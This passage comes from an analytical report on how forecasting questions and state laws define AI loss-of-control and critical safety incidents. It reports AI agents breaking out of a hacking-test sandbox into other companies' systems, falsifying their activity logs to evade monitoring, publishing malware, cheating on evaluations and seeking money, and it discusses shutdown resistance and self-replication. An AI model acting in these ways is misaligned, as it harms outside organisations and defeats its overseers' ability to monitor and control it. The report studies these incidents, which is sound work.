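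KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear, because the exclusion applies only to deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, and this evaluation measured hacking. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI's monitoring. One could argue that this met the law's fourth definition, if it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. KQED's reading may still be right, because the risk condition is demanding and the law gives no test for it. But careful readers could disagree, so a forecasting question that borrows the definition has to specify whose reading counts.

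Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger SB 53 either.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom told state agencies to draft AI safety measures, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from the vetoed bill, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols, and mentions a new law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework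 is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards in November. An executive order can't rewrite a definition in a statute, so the legislature would have to pass another law to change the four kinds of incident.

### New York and the federal government

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident almost word for word as California does. The main difference is timing. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says California's duty applies only when an incident has definitely taken place. A developer with strong but incomplete evidence would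 therefore have to report in New York but might be able to wait in California. Both states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Wiley Rein's summary of the four kinds of incident omits the exclusion for tests, which is a good reason to copy definitions from the statute. Ziosi and colleagues say in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

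The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, when Mission Local reported on the intrusion's aftermath. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of AI incidents, including loss of control. The federal government may weaken the state definitions. Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* describes a December 2025 White House order directing officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws.

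Even without a conflict, federal rules could change where the reports go. Both states can let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard instead of the state's. New York would still receive copies of those reports, but California's law allows it to accept a federal standard that doesn't require reports to the state. A forecasting question that relied on California's reports could lose its source while it was still open.

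### Rival definitions of loss of control

Both state laws use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from other sources and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be and whether people can regain control. The table shows how several of them apply to the Hugging Face intrusion.

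| Definition | What it requires | Does the intrusion count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes, if read literally |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of several behaviours, such as acting contrary to instructions or beyond the intended scope | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | AI operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control" | No |
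| Stix and colleagues | Damage above about $1.4 billion that is difficult or impossible to contain | No, unless its costs were enormous |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results | Arguable |

The last row is arguable because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. OpenAI neither prevented the attack nor stopped it. If the definition concerns what OpenAI could have done once it knew, the answer is probably No.

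The EU's wording is broad enough to cover a case in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's database after people had told it to change nothing, since they could not "reliably direct" it. Stix and colleagues argue that the Code is not meant to cover such cases, because it classifies loss of control as a "systemic risk" with a significant effect on the EU market. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is broader still and would cover an agent that books the wrong flight, because the agent has acted contrary to its instructions, although most people would call that an ordinary failure.

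Stix and colleagues propose three grades instead. A "deviation", which they would not count as loss of control, causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

A review of 130 works on AI risk, conducted to set the boundaries, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded grade and four in the strict one. The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which used a threshold of $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, or about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation.

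They infer from the lack of smaller scenarios that the term does not apply to smaller events. This inference seems weak, because people who write about catastrophic risk tend to choose catastrophic examples.

Stix and colleagues' graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but they use the same dollar estimate for both. Suppose copies of an agent spread to thousands of computers and nobody can remove them for five years, but they do only $3 million of damage. The dollar estimate makes this a deviation, even though deviations are defined as easy to contain. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money may be an imperfect measure and that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. Money is a poor measure for forecasting close calls, since a disaster that someone narrowly prevents may cost nothing.

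The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats and lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift from intended behaviour.

Its warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 0 nobody has seen any of the signs, and at level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Level 3 requires several real-world incidents that follow a consistent pattern. The description of level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 controls have broken down, corrective measures do not work, and people have few ways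 to contain large-scale harm.

The intrusion could reasonably fit several of these levels. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it reached another company's live systems, which suggests at least level 2. The falsified logs and the harm to Hugging Face match parts of level 4, but a single intrusion is not "widespread", and the description leaves unclear whether level 4 requires every item on its list. The levels seem better suited to tracking changes in overall danger than to classifying a single event. A question writer could use the warning signs more easily, for instance by requiring evidence of concealment.

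### How much harm is enough

California and New York set their catastrophic threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU and the OECD count an incident as serious if it causes a single death. An early California Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives the figure as more than 100 deaths, so legislators later lowered the number of people but kept the dollar figure. The 2011 assessment that Stix and colleagues borrowed from used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for attacks on data.

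These numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but people can usually agree on how many died, whereas they may argue for weeks about whether harm was "serious". A fixed figure also stops a resolver from adjusting the standard after learning what happened. It lets forecasters compare answers too, since the probability of an event that kills at least 50 people can't exceed the probability of one that kills at least ten.

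A high threshold works badly for close calls because the deaths are hypothetical. Suppose one escape had a 10% chance of killing 40 people and another had a 1% chance of killing 60. The first has 4 expected deaths and the second has 0.6, but only the second could meet a threshold of 50 deaths. The valve case would also fail to meet it if only 20 people worked nearby, even if an explosion had very nearly happened. A question about close calls therefore needs a low threshold for possible harm, perhaps one death, and a separate condition for how close the harm came to happening.

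The phrase "single incident" can also be ambiguous. If an agent steals $10 million from each of 200 companies, the $2 billion total passes the $1 billion threshold only if the resolver counts the thefts as one incident. A question could avoid this dispute by adding up all harm caused within a stated period by the same agent or by copies with the same task.

A damage threshold set in dollars also needs rules for inflation and share prices. The 2011 figure of $1 billion had risen with inflation to about $1.4 billion by the time Stix and colleagues used it, and a threshold that isn't adjusted becomes easier to reach each year. New York's law does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. Without that rule, a frightening but harmless escape could pass $1 billion because investors sold a company's stock.

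The EU's test for critical infrastructure requires "serious and irreversible" disruption. Read literally, this could exclude a three-week blackout that ended when engineers restored the power, although any resulting deaths would count separately. Requiring irreversibility is especially awkward for close calls, because barriers often make harm reversible. If an agent deletes a hospital's records and staff restore them from a backup, the event is a close call because the backup prevented a disaster. A rule that ignored reversible damage would exclude it.

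### Why official reports may not settle a forecast

A question writer could try to avoid these problems by asking whether a company will report a critical safety incident to California. Such a report would be meaningful evidence, since California and New York both prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones.

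The public may never see these reports, because both states exempt them from their public-records laws, though officials can share them with other parts of government. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, California also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Those summaries are also confidential. KQED points out that no law requires AI companies to disclose such incidents publicly the way California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

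California will start publishing annual reports in 2027 and New York in 2028, but both will anonymise and aggregate the information. If California reported that it had reviewed two critical safety incidents, one could be a thief stealing a model's weights and using them to hurt someone, and the other could be a model deceiving its developer. A resolver who saw only the total could not tell whether either involved a misaligned AI.

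Many events will never enter the total because the duty to report covers so few organisations. If an agent built on a frontier model changes doses at a hospital, SB 53 doesn't require the hospital to report it. The model's developer must report only qualifying incidents that it discovers, and it may never hear about the doses. A company that trains only models below 10^26 operations has no duty to report. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their own smaller models but does not require it, even though the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. The definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer may also change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A forecasting question should therefore quote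 the version it uses.

It is also hard to know whether companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

An official announcement that an incident occurred would be good evidence for resolving a question Yes, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence for No. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a qualifying event happened last year, and that only a quarter of such events become public. If nothing has become public, the forecaster should lower the estimate only to 33%. A question can borrow a statute's wording and still accept other evidence, such as a company's own disclosure, court documents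 or an outside investigation. The public learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from the two companies and outside investigators, without any report under SB 53.

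## What past forecasting questions asked and how they fared

Forecasters were estimating the probability of AI break-ins, scams and disasters before California or New York defined a critical safety incident. Many of their questions are on Metaculus or Manifold, a market where people trade mainly with play money and a question's author often decides the answer. Few of these questions have reached their deadlines and some have only a handful of traders, so the probabilities are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. They are better evidence of how much wording affects forecasts, because questions with similar headlines have drawn very different probabilities.

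### Unauthorised access

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) opened on 9 December 2024 and closed the next day. Its 29 forecasters gave a 5% chance of such a report before 1 January 2025, and the question resolved No. Two months earlier, Metaculus forecasters had given a 95% chance of the same event by 2033. The two forecasts are consistent, because at a constant risk, a 95% chance over a little more than eight years means only about 2% for the last three weeks of 2024. If anything, the December forecasters thought the risk was higher.

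A copy of the longer question, Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, stood at 88% in April 2025. Narrower criteria seem to lower the probability, even with a later deadline. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* covers only deployed systems and serious security incidents, and its traders put the chance at 61% by the end of 2045. Together, these figures imply at least a 27% chance that an AI breaks into another computer before 2033 but no AI causes a serious incident of this kind by 2045. Only three people had traded on the second market, so perhaps nobody holds both views.

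Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), which opened in May 2025, asks for a date instead of a probability. It covers access to systems outside the AI's "designated environment". In July 2025 the median forecast was 10 July 2028, and forecasters gave a 25% chance of such access before 30 January 2027. By November, the median among 16 forecasters was 20 November 2028.

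The Hugging Face intrusion fits the headline closely. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported it the following July, more than two years before the November median. Epoch AI, a research group, wrote that the details would have been hard to predict, but that it had expected, based on benchmarks and expert assessments, that frontier models with safeguards disabled could carry out such an attack. The forecasters may have known this too, but an escape also requires an operator who leaves such a model a way out, and benchmarks of hacking skill don't measure how likely that is.

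Even when an event is clear, its date may be in doubt. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases that the company found by reviewing transcripts of its evaluations. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. A resolver who had entered "July 2026" in August would have given a date at least two months too late. The questions with yearly deadlines avoid this problem because they are about whether an event will "be reported", but their answers then depend on disclosure as well as on what AI systems do.

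Requiring proof can also greatly lower a forecast. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that somebody would confirm before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had taken OpenAI model weights. If a real theft had only an even chance of being confirmed by then, that 7% would correspond to a 14% chance of theft.

A related market, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights*, stood at 41% in May 2026. It resolves Yes only if one of four named companies discloses a cyberattack and believes that the attackers stole a proprietary model's weights. An automated trader that worked from these criteria estimated 18% and bet on No, while other traders may have relied on the market's title. The automated trader considered an April case in which someone gained unauthorised access to an Anthropic model, but using a model without permission is different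 from taking its weights.

### What the AI has to do

Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* had a deadline at the end of 2024 and resolved No. Its unusually careful criteria required the AI to take concrete steps, in the real world and of its own accord, that either worked or had "a plausible chance of succeeding" against intelligent humans. The author would accept evidence that was about 90% certain, including a company's statement that experts widely believed.

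The author also gave examples. A consumer drone that flew away because its owner meant to switch it off would count, and so would a chatbot that tricked a researcher into running code that kept the chat open. A chatbot that pleaded with its user would not count, nor would rumours on Twitter or a study designed to make an AI resist. A military drone that attacked its operator for unknown reasons would not count either, because the cause might have had nothing to do with shutdown. These examples are probably more useful than the definitions, because a resolver can compare a new case with them, whereas "plausible" is as vague here as it is in the OECD's definition of a hazard.

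Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* is much broader and stood at 89% in July 2025. It resolves Yes if the public learns that a major AI has done serious harm, or tried to, without being trained to be harmful. The author reads "attempts" liberally because many models have no meaningful agency. A chatbot that started telling people not to install security updates on their phones would count, even if it had no plan.

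It is still unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualifies, even though the criteria are very broad. The author wants to catch AI systems that spontaneously develop harmful goals, and so excludes an AI that escapes from a real sandbox after a student trains it to escape from toy ones. The intrusion is rather like that case, because OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test when they escaped. But it is also rather like a case the author would count, in which a chatbot's output lets it take over the servers it runs on.

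Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* series includes a question, copied from Metaculus, on whether an AI will scam somebody before 2030 without being explicitly told to. It stood at 60% in July 2025. The scam must succeed and cost the victim at least $500. The resolver must also establish, roughly as one would for a human scammer, that the AI intended to scam. Logs of its reasoning could show this. The scam still counts if a user told the AI to make $1,000 "WHATEVER IT TAKES!", but not if the user told it to do anything illegal.

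The scam question excludes the results of safety tests. This makes sense when the victims are imaginary, but the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases all began in tests and reached real organisations. If an agent in a safety test had escaped and cheated a real person out of $500, the question would probably have stayed open. A better rule might exclude only harm confined to the test.

Another question in the Manifold series is whether an AI will copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030. At least ten of the devices must belong to someone other than the main owner, and at least one of the copies must go on to replicate itself. Traders put the probability at 82% in January 2025. The criteria accept "either an accident or an intentional release", so the 82% includes the chance that a criminal releases an AI-powered virus that then spreads without further human control.

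### Harm and blame

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage during 2026 to resolve yes, and it stood at 25% in May 2026. It excludes human misuse and harm from an AI "operating as designed". But it defines loss of control to include any AI that operates in ways its developers did not intend, which could cover an ordinary malfunction. It also counts economic harm from market disruptions. The background text mentions a chatbot error that wiped $100 billion off a company's share value. If such losses count, an embarrassing mistake could cause 1,000 times the required damage.

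Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* sets a threshold of $1 billion or 100 deaths and generally excludes swings in share prices. Each death counts as $10 million, so 50 deaths and $500 million in damage would also be enough. In July 2025 traders gave such an event a 15% chance of happening by the end of 2025, 34% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. The 19-point increase for 2026 alone is not far below the 25% for an event a tenth as costly.

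Different rules about blame may explain part of this. A trader asked about a case in which people failed to make the regular checks on an AI that their contract required, and the author called it "a clear YES". A disaster could also count if a person asked an AI to cause it, as long as the AI did the planning. The two markets' figures also date from almost a year apart, and thin trading may matter as much as wording. The yearly figures on the $1 billion market imply that the chance of an event, if none had happened before, would be 4% in 2029 and 36% in 2030, a jump that is hard to explain.

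A larger group of 136 forecasters put the chance of a similar harm at 80% in January 2025. Their question, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, uses the same thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion. "Malfunction" can include errors as well as misalignment, so the 80% is not a forecast of misalignment alone.

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* has a threshold of a million deaths and a much stricter rule about blame. The AI's actions must be "not reasonably predictable by its operators", and cases in which operators knew the risks and ignored them do not count. In February 2026 its eight traders gave 3% for an event before 2030 and 22% for none by 2100. The rule makes the question harder to resolve Yes as the danger becomes clearer, because published warnings make later disasters easier to predict. After the disclosures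 of 2026, for example, an operator could hardly claim that an escape from a test was unforeseeable.

These markets differ in too many ways to show how the threshold alone affects a forecast. A draft Metaculus question, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause*, would have made that easier because it listed five thresholds, from 100 deaths to a million, under one headline. In December 2024 it was still waiting for a moderator's approval.

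Two other questions about harm had deadlines at the end of 2024. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) counted only a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, and forecasters gave it about a 1% chance. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* included attacks by people who used language models, and required only one death, $10 million in damage or a large organisation unable to function. Both resolved No, as did the 2024 questions on unauthorised access and shutdown. These four results are poor evidence of skill, because a forecaster who gave every question 1% and one who gave them all 10% would both have expected roughly this outcome.

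### How each choice changes the probability

The table compares seven of these questions on four choices. "Not stated" means that the criteria leave the matter to the resolver.

| Question | Is an attempt enough? | Can it happen in a test? | Can a person ask for it? | Does it count if the operator was careless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown by the end of 2024 | Yes, if it could plausibly work | Not in a simulation or a study designed to elicit it | No | Not stated |
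| "Rogue AI" by 2029 | Yes, read liberally | Not if someone trained the AI to break out | Not stated | Not stated |
| Copying onto 50 devices | No | Not stated | Yes | Yes, if it led to an accidental release |
| $500 scam | No | Not in a safety test | Not explicitly | Not stated |
| $100 million of damage in 2026 | No | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| $1 billion or 100 deaths | No | Not stated | Yes, if the AI does the planning | Yes |
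| A million deaths | No | Not stated | No | Not if the operator knew the risk |

The most neglected choice is whether to count cases involving careless operators. Only the last two authors addressed it directly, one of them only because a trader asked. Yet excluding such cases would rule out nearly every escape, so this choice may affect the answer more than any other.

Together, the four choices can greatly change the probability of a question headlined "Will a rogue AI cause serious harm?" As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that, before some deadline, the public learns of an AI agent that attempted serious harm. If there is a 60% chance that at least one of these attempts succeeds, a question that requires success should get 54%. Excluding everything that began in a test might halve this to 27%. If there is a two-in-three chance that at least one of the remaining events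 happened without a person asking for it, adding that requirement lowers the figure to 18%. If there is a one-in-three chance that any of those involved a careful operator, requiring that too lowers it to 6%.

### The "first real AI safety incident"

Leaving the definition to one person does not solve the problem. At the end of 2024, Rob Toews, a venture capitalist who writes for Forbes, predicted that the "first real AI safety incident" would occur in 2025. The Manifold question *The first real AI safety incident will occur* reproduces his prediction. Toews had in mind something very like a close call, because he expected people to detect and neutralise the incident before it did any real harm. For example, an AI might try to copy itself to another server or hide its abilities during an evaluation.

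The market's creator promised to follow Toews's grade even if others disagreed. In October 2025 the market stood at 40%. One trader would have bet it down to 20% under stricter criteria, but did not because many of the earlier grades seemed questionable. Another comment argued that a Tesla driving itself into a truck could count as an AI safety incident, which would mean the first one happened long ago.

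Toews (2025), in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, marked the prediction "Wrong". The main candidate for fulfilling it was a hacking campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model Claude. Toews rejected it because humans had set the goals and Claude had done what they wanted. This seems right, but he also applied a narrower standard than the prediction had set. The prediction included an AI that hid its abilities in order to advance "whatever goals it has been given", but in grading it Toews required an AI that formed its own goals, in explicit conflict with what its users intended. An agent that broke into a company to do better on a test its developer had set would fit the prediction well but the grading standard less well. A written rule on whether assigned goals count would have settled this in advance.

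### Which questions are worth asking

Even when a question has clear criteria, its answer may not teach anybody much. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), who work at or with the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for questions whose answers would change forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. They scored each question by its value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their extinction forecast.

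Their main score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove on average. Uncertainty here means entropy. For a probability p it is H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. If c is the event in the question and U is extinction, then:

**share removed = 1 − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))] ÷ H(P(U))**

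One participant in the study put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, but would have raised it to 10% if a particular event happened. The participant gave that event only a 0.5% chance. A question about that event would remove about 25% of the participant's uncertainty, which is a very high score. The next table applies the formula to invented events, for a forecaster who initially gives catastrophe a 10% chance.

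| Invented event | Chance of the event | Catastrophe forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI "attempts" some harm, read liberally | 89% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| An AI agent escapes and nearly kills someone | 50% | 15% | 5% | 4.5% |
| An AI agent kills thousands of people | 1% | 50% | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The broad question scores badly because the forecaster already expects a Yes, so getting one would barely change their views. The deaths would change the forecaster's views a lot, but they are so unlikely that the question will probably resolve No and change them very little. A close call can be the most informative of the three because it is uncertain and either answer would change the forecaster's views.

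McCaslin and colleagues held hour-long interviews, approximately, with 21 experts, most of whom were worried about AI, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Participants named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate of extinction risk, and a team turned these into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then scored the questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers chose a smaller set using these scores and others from colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters studied each question in this set for about 20 minutes, and eleven experts also rated some of them.

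For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The ninefold figure probably exaggerates the benefit of interviewing experts. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had already done well in a first round with some of the same superforecasters, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. The study therefore came closer to comparing the best of 75 questions with the most popular questions on two websites. Platforms don't select for informativeness, as the study notes, so the result is good evidence that it helps to look for informative questions, but weaker evidence about how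 to find them.

The next table gives each group's average probability for six events, and the average factor by which its members would multiply their extinction forecast if each event happened. The experts' average extinction forecast was initially about 17%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance and factor | Experts: chance and factor |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16%, ×13 | 37%, ×1.9 |
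| By 2030, after a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 32%, ×3.2 | 66%, ×1.1 |
| By 2030, experts think small groups will be able to make a pathogen that threatens extinction | 39%, ×1.9 | 25%, ×0.8 |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 38%, ×2.4 | 54%, ×1.4 |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little to reduce the risk | 6%, ×23 | Not asked |
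| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned | 34%, ×0.8 | 46%, ×1.5 |

The question about people losing access to money, voting or other basic activities scored highest in both groups among those that resolve by 2030. Its score among superforecasters comes mostly from the one participant whose forecast would have gone from 0.1% to 10%. The event could also happen without misalignment, since a government could order an AI system to freeze bank accounts. The question is also on Manifold as *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, where a trader objected to the criteria.

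The deception question is closer to a close call. The experts thought such an incident likely and would barely change their forecasts if it happened, presumably because they already assumed that AI systems would deceive people. The superforecasters thought it less likely and would roughly triple their forecasts. A sceptic and a pessimist can therefore reasonably react quite differently to the same close call. The experts would also lower their extinction forecasts, multiplying them by about 0.6, if developers never had to disable a power-seeking AI before 2050.

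These factors are all imprecise. No difference between individual questions in the main survey was statistically significant, and participants often gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their other answers until the researchers asked them to revise. The superforecasters' average for extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94% between two surveys, mainly because two people roughly quadrupled their estimates. This nearly fourfold rise happened without any of the events in the table, and it is larger than most of the factors the survey measured.

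The event in the power-seeking question may already have happened. Manifold's version, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, requires credible reports that developers tried to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it displayed one of several power-seeking behaviours. McCaslin and colleagues include hacking among these behaviours. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype involved, according to Fortune (2026). There is a good case for resolving the question Yes, 24 years before the deadline, although someone could object that a company can reactivate a stored model.

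The superforecasters who said in 2023 that they would multiply their forecasts of extinction by 2.4 may have been imagining an AI gathering money and influence for itself. Agents that broke into a company to cheat on a test meet the same criteria but are weaker evidence of that danger, so the superforecasters shouldn't necessarily apply that factor now. Broad criteria make this mismatch more likely, because mild events tend to happen before severe ones. Researchers could reduce it by asking forecasters how they would react to both the mildest event that counts and a typical one.

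## What controlled tests show about capability and intention

The log of a single event is rarely enough to establish how capable an AI agent was or what it was trying to do. People who agree on every fact of the Hugging Face intrusion can still disagree about both. Experimenters can run a model through the same situation many times, change one detail and see whether its behaviour changes. In the autumn of 2026, two organisations did this with real incidents.

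### Two ways to set a capability threshold

A question writer can require that a model has already demonstrated an ability in a test, such as copying itself to a new machine and keeping the copy running. Alternatively, the writer can treat the act itself as proof of ability, as when an agent reaches a real chemical plant and sends a command to a valve.

Requiring a demonstrated ability excludes clumsy systems, but it relies on test results that may be missing or wrong. Results may be missing because developers run models internally before anyone outside has tested them, and wrong because models can cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and says that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

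Judging an incident by what the agent did avoids these problems but can overstate the agent's ability when someone else's mistake made the act easier. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on, so getting out of the test environment was weak evidence of skill.

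The models' next actions are better evidence. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one model, Claude Mythos 5, took almost 1,900 actions. It published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes all of these machines belonged to security companies that examine new software. But the model looked for money online without success, the site took the software down within an hour, and the run ended when the session timed out.

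Those limits matter for forecasts of self-exfiltration or lasting loss of control. To keep running without its operator, an agent would have to copy its weights, find and pay for powerful computers, and start again elsewhere whenever somebody shut it down. Mythos 5 failed to get money, and its run did not test the other requirements.

Limited ability can easily look like good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises for the AI Security Institute. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they read its reasoning to find out why.

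| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
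| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might well have attempted it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that increasing capability may partly explain why OpenAI's next two models scored 7% and 32%.

For a question about close calls, judging by the act seems better, provided harm was possible without any further skill from the agent. The agent at the chemical plant meets this condition because the valve would have opened if it had been unlocked, while a weak model that only wrote a plan does not. Demonstrated ability is still useful when several steps remained, since someone then has to estimate whether the agent could have completed them.

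### What it means for an AI to intend something

Metaculus warns against questions about an AI's goals because even a clairvoyant might not know how to identify a goal. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining intention through what an agent would have done in other circumstances. As a working definition, forecasters can say that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not served that outcome.

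*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) expresses this idea mathematically. It assumes an agent that chooses the action with the best average results, judged by the agent's own preferences. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected whether the outcome occurred.

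Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the formal version can count outcomes that the agent doesn't believe it can influence. They instead propose that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob could get the money anyway, he would not light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

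Steps towards a goal also count as intended. If a robot resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee, it intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were sure of staying on anyway.

By this test, the agent at the plant intended to shorten delivery times and to open the valve as a means of doing so. It did not intend to hurt anyone, since it would still have opened the valve if people were going to be hurt whether or not it did. Its intentions also depend on its beliefs, so if it thought the plant was a simulation, it did not intend to open a real valve.

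A forecasting question that requires an agent to intend an unauthorised act will count many more events than one that requires it to intend harm. For example, an agent that breaks into a company's systems to cheat on a test intends the break-in, whether or not it intends to harm the company.

Ward and colleagues show that an observer can infer intentions from behaviour alone if the agent would make the best choice under every relevant change of circumstances. Current models are much less consistent than that, so researchers need to compare how often a behaviour occurs across many runs.

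### Grades of blame for a model

American criminal law commonly distinguishes four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The table adapts them to a model, with the hospital agent that changes patients' doses as the example.

| Grade | Meaning for a model | Hospital example | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
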